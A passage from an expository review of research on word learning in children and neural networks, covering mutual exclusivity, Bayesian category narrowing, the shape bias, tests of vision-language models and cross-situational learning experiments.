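P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object).

They calculated the probability on the right by dividing the word's similarity to the object by the total similarity of all words to that object. Suppose "dax" has a similarity of 0.2 to both a cup and an unnamed gadget, so similarity alone gives a tie. The cup has a well-learned name, so the similarities of all words to it might add up to 2, compared with 0.8 for the gadget. The speaker's probability of saying "dax" is then 0.2/2 = 0.1 for the cup and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the gadget, so the network chooses the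 gadget. This calculation expresses Clark's inference that someone who wanted the cup would have said "cup".

Gulordava and colleagues tried both remedies on transcripts of adults talking to young children, where a symbol stood for each object, and on photographs with captions. In the photographs, dogs were the unfamiliar objects, and training never paired a dog with any word for dogs. The table shows how often the networks matched a new word to the new object. Chance was 33% for the transcripts and 45% for the photographs.

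| What competed in training | Transcripts, by similarity | Transcripts, by speaker's likely word | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, by speaker's likely word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |

Networks with competition only among objects performed near chance unless their choices took into account what the speaker would have said. Competition among words helped even without this step. Combining both kinds worked best, especially on photographs, where a network must also learn to distinguish many similar-looking objects. The network's visual component had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes over a hundred dog breeds, which gave it some help with the dogs.

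The results show that a rule about words and an inference about speakers can produce the same choices, so researchers can't tell from the choices alone which one children use. The comparison with children is also imperfect. These networks had encountered "dax" many times before the test, always with an object it did not fit, unlike a child hearing the word for the first time.

### Models with speech and images

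The numbers that represent a written word in a network are random until the network is trained on that word, so a network that takes written words needs some other way to represent a new one. If the network takes sound instead, it can represent any new word by its sound. Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) used a network of this second kind in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, and kept the new words and objects out of its training entirely, even as examples of mismatches.

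They trained it on spoken words and photographs for 13 familiar kinds of thing, including clocks, elephants and horses. In each of 1,000 test trials, it received a new spoken word and two pictures, such as "guitar" with pictures of a guitar and an elephant. It matched the new word to the new object 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how much speech and how many images its components had processed beforehand. Chance was 50%. A different training formula raised the figure to 64%. The effect is real but small compared with the 84% scored by the two- and three-year-olds on the tablet.

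Nortje and colleagues tested two other explanations. When both pictures showed new objects, the network chose the right one about half the time, so it had not accidentally learned the new names. When the spoken word was familiar, it chose the familiar object in 70% to 87% of trials, so it was not simply choosing whatever was new.

The effect came from how training had arranged the familiar words and pictures. Training pushed the 13 familiar kinds far apart, and new words and new pictures ended up in the space between them, where on average they were closer to each other than to anything familiar. There were exceptions, such as the spoken word "bus", which the network matched to a boat rather than a bus in 91% of the trials that offered both, probably because the two words sound alike. The network's preference therefore didn't involve a rule that things have one name or a model of what the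 speaker would have said.

Members of the same team later trained versions of the network on combinations of English, French and Dutch. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneată, Nortje and colleagues, 2025) found that bilingual networks generally showed a weaker effect than monolingual ones, with some exceptions. Bilingual infants also show a weaker effect than monolingual infants. In the networks, this seems to be partly because the representations of familiar pictures were less spread out, which made new and familiar things easier to confuse. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in bilingual children.

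Larger vision-language models have seen far more images and text, and Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested several of them in May 2025. They built computer-generated rooms with everyday toys and 64 invented objects, and asked questions such as "Where is the dax?" The model had to mark the object in the image. Thai and colleagues reassigned the made-up words to objects for each run, and counted only scenes in which the model could also find the familiar objects. If a is the probability that the model marks the new object and b the probability that it marks a familiar one, the score is

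(a − b) / (a + b).

A score of 1 means that it always chose the new object, and −1 that it always chose a familiar one.

| Model | One familiar object, one new | Two familiar objects, one new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CogVLM | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| F-LMM | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| LISA | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| Sa2VA | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.11 | −0.68 |

Thai and colleagues conclude that the bias is weak and that adding a second familiar object sharply reduces it. The first conclusion fits most of the models, though CogVLM scored 0.47, which means it chose the new object in about 74% of the cases where it chose either object. The average drop was 0.46, but most of that is what random choice would produce. A model that picked at random would score 0 with one familiar object and −0.33 with two, because two of the three choices would then be wrong. CogVLM stayed well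 above chance.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's general-purpose model, marked nothing for the new word in nearly 90% of cases, so its score depends on the few that remain. When it marked nothing, it did not show mutual exclusivity, but it also did not assign the new word to a familiar object. All the models did better when the prompt first listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax", though such a list nearly gives away the answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores may not hold for the much stronger models in use at the end of 2026.

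### Does the bias need things to name?

A text-only model cannot see objects. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested for mutual exclusivity in 45 small models with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on about four million words of child-directed speech. There were five copies for each combination of three model sizes, from 2.9 million to 33.5 million weights, and three lengths of training.

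The main test used sentences such as "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a" and measured the probability that the next word would be "cup". Cacioli reasoned that a model with the bias should give "cup" a lower probability after "that is a cup", since one of the two objects already had that name. Instead, the probability rose in 85% to 100% of items, depending on the model's size and training. The average increase was by a factor of about 1.8 in the largest models with the longest training and more than four in some small ones.

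The training text explains this. Parents repeat themselves ("That's a ball. See the ball?"), and in these transcripts a common noun had a 36% chance of reappearing within three sentences. Sentences that mentioned two of the test nouns were extremely rare.

However, the test is a doubtful measure of mutual exclusivity. The bias concerns a second name for the same object, and "that is a cup, this is a cup" gives no object a second name. A child with a strong bias could complete the sentence with "cup" if there were two cups. Cacioli also ran a test with made-up words, which was closer to the original task. The models passed it more often when the sentence left out the familiar object, so any apparent success came from similarities between the embeddings of the made-up words. But those embeddings were slightly altered copies of the embeddings of rare nouns, and the models had never trained on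 the made-up words. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat a new word that it could use properly.

Cacioli suggests that mutual exclusivity may need referents, since the positive results all come from models that have objects or images for words to refer to. Referents are not enough, though, because Gandhi and Lake's networks had them and showed the opposite tendency. The referents also don't have to be pictures. In the transcript experiment by Gulordava and colleagues, each object was only a symbol, yet the effect was strong. It came from words competing for a particular object. Words also compete when a text-only model is trained, but they compete for the next position in a sentence, where the word that has just appeared is often the right one.

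A larger text-only model might still represent the things a passage describes, and words could then compete to name them. Experiments on models with at most 33.5 million weights can't rule this out, and Cacioli leaves the possibility open. Cacioli also acknowledges that the argument compares separate studies, which differ in many ways besides whether the models had referents. A better experiment would train the same network with and without images, then give both versions a story in which a cup and an unnamed gadget are on a table and someone asks for the dax.

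## How far a new noun extends: category level and shape

Knowing which object a new word refers to is only part of knowing its meaning. Suppose a father points at a Dalmatian and says "Look, a fep!" A child who understands that this dog is a fep still has to decide whether the word also covers other Dalmatians, other dogs or other animals. Mutual exclusivity doesn't help much, because the same animal is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal. Hearing more Dalmatians called feps can't rule out the wider meanings either, since every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal.

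### One Dalmatian against three

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposed that people narrow the meaning of a new word like "fep" by noticing a coincidence. It would be odd for the first three feps to all be Dalmatians if the word meant "dog", but not if it meant "Dalmatian".

To turn this into a calculation, they assumed that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers. Write h for a candidate meaning and |h| for the number of things it covers. The chance of picking any particular thing is then 1/|h|, and the chance of picking a particular series of n examples, X, is 1/|h|ⁿ. Bayes' rule gives

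P(h | X) ∝ P(h) / |h|ⁿ

for every meaning that covers all the examples. (A meaning that leaves one out gets a probability of zero.) P(h) is the prior, which is how plausible the learner found the meaning before seeing any examples. Dividing by |h|ⁿ is what Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle. It favours smaller categories, and each new example multiplies their advantage.

Suppose a child knows 5 Dalmatians, 20 dogs (including the Dalmatians) and 80 animals (including the dogs), and finds the three meanings equally plausible at first. Each percentage in the table is a meaning's weight, 1/|h|ⁿ, divided by the total of the three weights.

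| Meaning of "fep" | Things covered | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatian | 5 | 1/5, or 76% | 1/125, or 98.4% |
| Dog | 20 | 1/20, or 19% | 1/8,000, or 1.5% |
| Animal | 80 | 1/80, or 5% | 1/512,000, or 0.02% |

To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the child adds up the probabilities of the meanings that include poodles. The total is 24% after one Dalmatian and less than 2% after three.

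Two older theories of word learning don't predict this change. If learners only rule out meanings that conflict with the evidence, the second and third Dalmatians should make no difference, because they rule out nothing new. If learners count how often a word appears with each feature, they have no reason to prefer one meaning either, because "fep" has appeared with both Dalmatian features and dog features every time.

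Xu and Tenenbaum tested the prediction by showing 22 university students either one or three examples of a new word in a frog puppet's language. The students then picked out the other things the word applied to from 24 photographs. After seeing one Dalmatian, they usually included other dogs, but after seeing three, they rarely did. The same happened with peppers and trucks.

A first experiment on three- and four-year-olds, who chose among real toys, gave a similar but weaker result. It was also flawed because children who saw three examples heard the word three times as often as those who saw one. In the next experiment, the experimenter therefore named one object three times for half of the 36 children, and three objects once each for the other half. It also used terriers instead of Dalmatians, which some children had found unusually interesting, perhaps because of a popular cartoon film.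 The table shows how often people applied the word to each kind of thing.

| Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians or terriers) | Other dogs | Other animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

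The percentages also include the matching peppers and vehicles. Hearing the word three times for one object did not narrow its meaning the way hearing it for three objects did, so the children were tracking the examples and not just how often they heard the word. More varied examples widened the meaning. After hearing the word for three different animals, adults extended it to 87% of the other animals and children to 62%.

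The adults' 76% for other dogs after one example is far above the 24% in the worked example. Xu and Tenenbaum's actual model, which estimated the size of each category from people's ratings of how similar the objects looked, also predicted too little extension to other dogs. This happened even though its prior already favoured distinctive categories, whose members resemble one another much more than they resemble anything else.

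They therefore added a further preference for everyday categories such as "dog", "truck" and "pepper", which psychologists call basic-level categories. The reason is that adults nearly always use these names. Someone who sees a Dalmatian will usually call it a dog and only occasionally a Dalmatian or an animal, so a new word is more likely to be a word of this kind. Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of basic-level categories by ten. Doing the same in the worked example raises the probability that a poodle is a fep to 72% after one Dalmatian and 14% after three, compared with the adults' 76% and 16%. (The match is partly luck, because the numbers of animals were chosen for easy arithmetic.)

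With this addition, the correlation between the model's predictions and the adults' choices rose from 0.89 to 0.99. Some improvement was guaranteed because the factor of ten was fitted to the adults' choices. The addition did not improve the fit to the children's choices, where the correlation was 0.91 without it and 0.89 with it. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that most nouns are like "dog", and that preschoolers have not yet fully learned this.

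### A dispute about timing and order

The size principle makes sense only if the speaker chose the examples because the word applies to them. Suppose instead that a child runs up to three Dalmatians and asks what each is called. All three are Dalmatians because Dalmatians interest her. The answer would have been "fep" each time whether the word means "Dalmatian" or "dog", so there is no division by |h|ⁿ, and the three answers tell her no more than one would. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) reports that in later experiments, learners narrowed the word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

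Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, offered an explanation that involves no reasoning about how the speaker chose the examples. In their account, people who see three Dalmatians side by side compare them, which draws attention to their shared details and makes these easier to remember. Outside the laboratory, examples of a word usually come one at a time. When they showed each picture by itself for one second, the narrowing disappeared, and people extended the word somewhat more widely after three examples than after one.

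Lewis and Frank express these results as standardised effect sizes, where a positive number means that three examples narrowed the word's meaning. The effect was 2.0 for Xu and Tenenbaum's adults. It was −0.61 and −0.30 in the two experiments that showed pictures one at a time, and both confidence intervals included zero. The evidence for a reversal was therefore weak, but the large original effect was clearly absent.

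However, Spencer and colleagues had also changed the order of the trials. Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment on adults began with the one-example trials, while the experiments with separate pictures began with the three-example trials. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each to find out which change mattered. Each cell of the table gives the range of effect sizes from three experiments.

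| How the examples appeared | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| One at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The order of the trials had a very large effect. Timing had almost no effect as long as the one-example trials came first. Lewis and Frank think that people who had just seen three Dalmatians treated the single Dalmatian in a later trial as a fourth example, so they gave the word in that trial a narrow meaning too. This left no difference between the one-example and three-example trials.

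This explanation fits badly with the finding that the order mattered just as much when the later trial used a different made-up word, since people normally expect a different word to mean something different. Lewis and Frank suggest that people paid little attention to the words because nobody tested them on the words afterwards. If so, the task may measure how people guess which category an experimenter has in mind more than how they learn a noun. Lewis and Frank have only what they call a "highly speculative" explanation for why the effect reversed when three examples came first and appeared one at a time.

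Trial order can't explain the narrowing itself, though. In *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) assigned 511 people to different conditions to keep one trial from affecting another. They found narrowing whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, and even when the three examples were identical.

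In *Learning words in space and time*, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) built a model of attention and memory that reproduces both the narrowing and its reversal. Adults clearly narrow a word's meaning after several similar examples, but researchers still dispute whether this comes from statistical reasoning, from comparing and remembering the examples, or from both.

### The preference for shape

People in these experiments already knew the categories and only had to work out which one the word named. A child who meets an unfamiliar rubber gadget called a "dax" has no existing category for it. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) studied this situation by teaching young children a name for a new object and then showing them objects that differed from it in some way. According to Xu and Tenenbaum's summary, two-year-olds preferred to extend the name to objects of the same shape over objects of the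 same texture, size or colour. This preference, called the shape bias, works well for words like "cup" and "chair" but would mislead children about "sand".

In Xu and Tenenbaum's formula, the shape bias is part of the prior. A single red cube called a dax fits both "cube" and "red thing", and if there are about as many cubes as red things, the size principle gives both meanings about the same likelihood.

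A 2002 training study by Smith, Jones and colleagues suggests that children can get this prior from learning names. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, describes how the researchers spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of categories whose members all had the same shape. Children of this age usually don't yet extend new nouns reliably by shape, but the trained children began to do so, even with objects and names that weren't in the training. They must have learned the shape that went with each name and also that things with the same name tend to share a shape, which is a generalisation about categories in general, or an overhypothesis. The study shows that teaching names can produce the bias, though ordinary children might also acquire it in other ways.

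Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) worked out how a learner could infer an overhypothesis from examples. In a simplified version of their model, there are ten shapes, all equally common in the world as a whole. A number α describes how mixed categories tend to be. If α is small, nearly everything in a category has the same shape, while if it is large, every category contains about the same mixture as the rest of the world. After seeing n members of a category, m of them with a particular shape, the learner expects the next member to have that shape with probability

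(m + α/10) / (n + α).

After one round dax, m and n are both 1, so the probability that the next dax is round is 92% if α is 0.1 but 18% if α is 10.

The learner has to infer α. Suppose she has seen two cups, two balls, two spoons, two shoes and two books, and the members of each pair had the same shape. Each match has a probability of 92% if α is 0.1 and 18% if α is 10. Together, the five matches favour the smaller value by a factor of about (0.918/0.182)⁵, or roughly 3,300. If the colours within the pairs usually differed, the same reasoning favours a large α for colour. These ten familiar objects are enough to make the learner expect the next dax to share the first one's shape but not its colour, which is the shape bias.

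The calculation shows how much a few named objects can reveal about categories in general, but it isn't evidence that toddlers do anything similar. It also assumes that the learner can already separate shape from colour and tell when two shapes are the same. Acquiring those abilities may be the harder part for a real child or a network that receives only pixels.

### Image networks with and without a shape bias

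In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues applied the children's test to image networks. They showed networks trained to classify photographs a picture of an object, a second picture that matched it in shape, and a third that matched it in colour. They then measured which of the two matches each network represented as more similar to the first picture. The networks tended to favour shape, but the strength of this preference changed during training and differed between networks that were identical except for their random starting values.

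Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on the ImageNet photographs favour texture over shape, while people do the opposite. These findings are compatible, because a network can rank shape above colour and texture above both. Whether a network has a shape bias therefore depends on which feature shape is compared with.

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared how children and a neural network learned the same new categories. Twenty-four children aged five to seven learned six categories over Zoom. For each category, a child saw six pairs of cartoon-like objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six pairs ("These are both modis", or "Only this is a modi") and said only "Look at these!" for the rest. A modi might be any object with a certain shape, size or surface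 pattern. The child then looked for modis among 12 new objects. In the easier, "aligned" version, the pairs made the important feature easy to spot, for example by showing two objects that differed only in that feature.

The network was an 18-layer image classifier that processed both objects in each pair. It had no language component, so a "name" was just a signal that an object belonged to the category. Qiu and Leong trained it on the pictures for 200 rounds from each of 20 different starting points. The table shows the proportion correct.

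| Feature and version | Children, one pair named | Network, one pair named | Children, six pairs named | Network, six pairs named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape, aligned | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Shape, not aligned | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern, aligned | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Pattern, not aligned | 81% | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Size, aligned | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Size, not aligned | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

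Shape was easy and size was hard for the children, while the reverse was true for the network. Extra naming made no reliable difference to the children overall, but it helped the network with shape when the pairs were aligned. The children's difficulty with size would be expected of learners who have found that size rarely determines what a thing is called. The network had no such experience, and size is easy to detect in an image because a bigger object fills more of it.

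Qiu and Leong tried to compare the two learners fairly, but the conditions still differed. For the pairs without names, the network, unlike the children, received a signal telling it whether the two objects belonged together. Qiu and Leong define the children's score as how many of the six true modis a child found, so a child who chose all 12 objects would score 100%. The network's score counts both missed modis and objects wrongly identified as modis. The children also had at least five years of looking at things and learning their names, while the network seems to have had no earlier training, since Qiu and Leong list pretraining as a question for future work. A network first trained on ordinary scenes, such as video from a child's head camera, would be a closer match.

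Networks can learn the shape bias too, given suitable experience. Qiu and Leong cite a 2018 study by Feinman and Lake in which simple networks acquired the bias from only three or four examples and then learned new categories more efficiently, as children do. The network in the 2026 comparison therefore shows what happens without such experience, and is not evidence that networks can't acquire the bias.

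### New nouns in vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on large numbers of both pictures and nouns. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers photographed toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours from various angles. Each block could appear in the prompt as a photograph or as a phrase such as "a red cube", so they could ask the same model the same question in either form.

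They used three tasks. In the first, the model saw three blocks of the same shape and colour with a made-up name, and had to say whether the name applied to a block that matched them in only one respect. In the second, it learned that a green cube was a dax and a yellow sphere was a fep, and then had to name a yellow cube. In the third, which used no names, it had to pick the odd one out from a group where one block had an unusual shape and another an unusual colour.

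On average, all three models preferred shape to colour, and in both naming tasks the preference was stronger with photographs than with text. In the odd-one-out task, Gemini again relied on shape more with photographs, but Claude relied on it more with text. GPT-4o also relied on shape more with text, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Word order in the text also mattered. The models relied more on shape after reading about "an object that has shape cube and color red" than after reading the same description with the colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that a model might treat a description much as a reader would, because people mention what they think is relevant and sometimes put the most useful detail first. A photograph shows every feature at once, so it gives no such hint. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and simpler effects of word order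 could produce the same result.

This also complicates comparisons with children. A child who sees a red cube has to decide for herself that shape matters, whereas a model that reads "a red cube" gets a description in which someone has already separated shape from colour and made "cube" the noun. The weaker bias with text is therefore surprising, and a text-only version of a word-learning test can't replace the original.

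An appendix reports a test modelled on Xu and Tenenbaum's, but with shapes and colours instead of Dalmatians and dogs. Allen and colleagues give results only for Gemini 1.5, which was shown one example, three examples of the same shape and colour, or three examples that varied in shape, colour or both. If Gemini followed the same logic as people, it should ignore colour after seeing three daxes of the same shape in different colours. There was "a hint" of this, as Gemini extended the name by shape more often when the examples' colours varied, and by colour more often when their colours were the same. But the results were noisy, and Gemini extended the name surprisingly little when the examples varied in both shape and colour.

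Such answers are hard to interpret. For example, in the naming task with three matching blocks, GPT-4o and Claude both rejected every block that matched in only one respect when the descriptions were given as text and the order of features varied. The size principle favours "red cube" over "cube" and "red thing" after three red cubes, so the models could be narrowing the word's meaning as people do. The rejections could equally come from a general tendency to answer no. Comparing them with the models' answers after a single red cube would help distinguish these explanations.

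### How much change a name survives

The experiments so far use a few sharply different objects. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, instead changed objects gradually to see when people and models would stop using a new name. Their Novel Visual References collection starts from 90 computer-generated pictures. A third show familiar things such as a chair, a third show mixtures such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and the rest show objects that resemble nothing real. Every object got a made-up name, even the chair, which became a "blomwich". Software then altered each picture in 11 ways, repeating each alteration up to 20 times, which made 19,176 pictures. Some alterations removed or added parts or deformed the shape, while others changed the colour, texture, background or drawing style.

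Thirty English-speaking adults each judged 80 pairs of images, each pair made up of an original and an altered version. They rated whether both images could be called by the new name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five vision-language models answered the same question: Qwen2-VL, Idefics3, Molmo2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

People and models ranked the alterations in the same order. Adding or removing parts made them least willing to keep the name, followed by deforming the shape and then by making the drawing cruder. Changes of colour and texture mattered much less. Tür and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between people's average ratings and those of each model. These correlations are less informative than they look because they combine all stages of alteration, and anyone who notices that a heavily altered picture looks different from the original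 will rate it lower.

The shared ranking is also weaker evidence for a shape bias than it seems, because the changes of shape may have altered the pictures more than the changes of colour did. The software was told to make a "bold and unmistakable" change of shape at each of the 20 steps, while the hue shifted gradually. This doesn't affect the comparison between people and models, because both judged the same pictures.

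In that comparison, the models kept applying the name to altered objects long after people rejected them, although both sets of ratings responded to the same changes. By the tenth round of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had dropped below 3, while most of the models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. For colour and texture, the models' ratings stayed close to people's.

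By the last round, people also rated altered versions of completely new objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues connect this with the theory that people think of an established category as having an underlying nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler explanation may be that someone who learns that a chair is called a "blomwich" can take the word to mean "chair", and already knows how much chairs can vary. Someone who sees a completely new object has no such category to rely on, and a single picture gives little idea of how much blomwiches differ.

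Some of the models' high ratings may reflect a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of entirely different objects and asked whether both could have the same made-up name. Its most common answer was 3, but in 30% of cases it answered 6. The 30 people each saw five pairs of unrelated pictures as an attention check, and all of them disagreed every time. A high rating from Qwen2-VL is therefore poor evidence that it has extended a name from one object to another. Nobody ran the 1,000-pair test on the other four models, so it is unknown how much a tendency to agree explains their ratings.

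In a different task, with no yes-or-no question, the models saw several captioned pictures, one of them with the new name, and had to complete a caption for the altered object. They used the new name most for completely new objects and least for familiar ones, which often got their ordinary names, much as mutual exclusivity would predict. A model can therefore answer yes when asked whether a chair could be called a blomwich, yet still call it a chair when it has to supply the name. The correlation between the two tasks was only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

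### Can a text-only model learn an overhypothesis?

Cacioli tried to test Kemp's idea directly by training small text-only models, with 3.4 million to 25.6 million weights, from scratch. The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" stands for a shape, "zeppo" for a colour and "frell" for a texture. Every blicket was mundi, but blickets varied in colour and texture. The other 31 nouns followed the same pattern, each with its own fixed shape, so a learner could discover that things with the same name always share a shape.

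Cacioli compared the probabilities that models gave to the right shape word and to another shape word. The right word was more probable 100% of the time for nouns from the training text, but only 51% to 52% of the time for nouns that had never appeared in training (chance was 50%). Cacioli concludes that the models had memorised the individual nouns perfectly but had not formed the overhypothesis.

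But the main test doesn't show the model any example of the new noun. It presents a noun such as "zull" and counts as correct whichever shape word Cacioli's program had assigned to it, which the model had no way of finding out. Knowing that all zulls have the same shape doesn't tell anyone what that shape is. A child with a perfect shape bias would have to guess as well, and so would Kemp's ideal learner. With no examples, m and n in the formula above are both 0, which leaves

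(α/10) / α = 1/10

for every shape, whatever the value of α. In a choice between two shape words, that is 50%. Any learner would score at chance on this test, so the result says nothing about whether the models had learned the overhypothesis.

The study's many controls can't fix this. Cacioli varied the size of the models, the amount of training text and the patterns in it, but the scores necessarily stayed near 50%. When Cacioli ran Kemp's model on the text, it inferred an α of 0.005 from the main version and 0.78 from a version in which no single feature was consistent across nouns, which confirms that the text contained the pattern. A proper test could have measured how much one example of a zull raises a learner's expectation that the next zull will have the same shape. That probability would rise from 10% to 99.6% for a learner with an α of 0.005, and from 10% to 61% for one with an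 α of 0.78.

Cacioli acknowledges that the main test gives no examples and reports a follow-up that gives one. When the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" came before the question, the average rank of the correct shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. Cacioli takes this to mean that the example only made certain words more likely in that kind of sentence and didn't teach the model anything about zulls.

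The follow-up has its own problem, because the models had never trained on the new nouns and their embeddings were still close to their starting values. Inside the network, the representations of different new nouns had an average similarity of 0.999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. A model that represents "zull" and another new noun almost identically will apply information about zulls to both, whether or not it has the overhypothesis. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' embeddings with those of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735, which confirms that the untrained embeddings were the source of the problem.

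Other results from the study show more about what the models had learned. In one version of the text, some categories had a fixed shape and others a fixed texture, and the two groups appeared in different sentence patterns. For the fixed-texture categories, the models chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases when the question included the sentence pattern, but in only 14% to 24% when it gave the noun alone. They were relying on the wording of the sentence, not on the kind of thing the noun named. Cacioli points out that text with so few sentence patterns may encourage such shortcuts, and that more varied text, or meta-learning on many small problems, might produce a different result.

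Even for trained nouns, recall was perfect only when the models chose between two words. When Cacioli looked at the word to which each model assigned the highest probability, one of the five training runs gave the correct shape for 66% of the nouns, and the other four gave it for none.

A fair test of the overhypothesis would need new nouns with clearly different embeddings and at least one example of each noun. Given that a zull is sallo, lavo and glaven, a model with the overhypothesis should predict that the next zull will also be sallo, but not particularly that it will be lavo or glaven. It should not extend the sallo prediction to a different noun.

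## A new word heard across ambiguous scenes

In most of the experiments so far, the learner could tell at once which object a new word named, because someone held the object up or because everything else in view already had a name. At home, a child may hear several unfamiliar words while looking at several unfamiliar things. She can still learn what a word means if she remembers what was in view each time she heard it. Finding a word's meaning from what recurs across several scenes is called cross-situational learning.

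Suppose a child hears three new words in three scenes, and nothing in any scene shows which word goes with which object.

| Scene | Words heard | Objects in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "dax", "fep" | whisk, funnel |
| 2 | "wug", "dax" | whisk, clamp |
| 3 | "fep", "wug" | clamp, funnel |

After scene 1, "dax" could name the whisk or the funnel. Scene 2 has no funnel, so a child who remembers both scenes can tell that the dax is the whisk. By the end, each word has occurred twice with its own object and once with each other object.

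### Adults and infants in the laboratory

Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, gave each of 38 students three larger versions of this puzzle, each with 18 new made-up words and 18 new pictures of uncommon objects. Each slide showed two, three or four objects, depending on the version, while a synthetic voice said their names in no particular order. Every word occurred six times, and training took less than six minutes per version. The students then heard one word at a time and chose among four pictures, so guessing would have averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 18.

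The students averaged more than 16 correct with two objects per slide, more than 13 with three and almost 10 with four. Before the test, many had said they knew none of the words. In a second experiment, always with four objects per slide, students learned about five words from a list of nine and more than nine from a list of 18. A longer list has an advantage because any particular wrong object appears less often with a given word.

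A year later, Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tried a simpler version on 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months. In under four minutes of training, the infants saw 30 slides, each with two brightly coloured shapes, and heard two of six words per slide. When they then heard one word while two shapes were in view, 46 of the 55 looked longer on average at the shape that had always accompanied it. Each age group showed a reliable preference for the matching shape for four of the six words.

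These infants were younger than the 17-month-olds who showed mutual exclusivity in Halberda's experiment, so comparing scenes may help children learn words before they can do so by elimination. But looking slightly longer at a shape is weaker evidence of learning than picking it out by name, and the test came immediately after training. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues note in *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (2023) that few experiments of this kind have tested whether learners retain the words.

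### Many tallies or one guess

Learners could solve these puzzles by keeping tallies. Each time they heard "dax", they would strengthen its link with every object in view, and eventually the link with the whisk would be the strongest. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, argue that people instead guess one meaning, remember only that guess, and check it the next time they hear the word. They keep the guess if the guessed object is there, and otherwise make a new one.

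The two methods differ after a mistake. Suppose the child guesses in scene 1 that the dax is the funnel, and scene 2 has no funnel. If she kept tallies, she knows that the whisk was there both times, but if she kept only her guess, she has to choose at random between the whisk and the clamp. On this second account, learning that seems slow is a series of one-shot guesses. The child has to remember only one pairing of word and object from one hearing to the next, though the two-year-olds in Horst and Samuelson's experiment often forgot even that within five minutes.

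The students' final scores can't show which method they used. Imagine someone who keeps one guess per word, never forgets it, and sees k objects each time. If wrong objects never reappeared with the word, the probability of having the right meaning after n hearings would be

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

With four objects and six hearings, this is 82%. Wrong objects sometimes reappeared in Yu and Smith's experiment, which lowers the figure to roughly 76%. The students scored about 55%, so a learner with a single guess and an imperfect memory could have done just as well.

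Researchers have to record every guess to tell the methods apart. Tamara Medina and colleagues did this in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011). They showed people silent videos of parents talking to toddlers, with a made-up word in place of one the parent had said. As Trueswell and colleagues report, people who had guessed wrongly on one video were right 11% of the time on the next. People who saw that next video without any earlier ones were right 9% of the time, so the earlier video had hardly helped.

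Trueswell and colleagues then used photographs, which ensured that the right object was in view. Fifteen students heard 12 new words five times each, clicking on one of five pictures each time. They did better than chance at the next hearing after a correct guess, but after a wrong one they were at chance and didn't look at the right object more than at the others. In two more experiments, some scenes had only two objects, and Trueswell and colleagues again concluded that people had not remembered the object they hadn't chosen.

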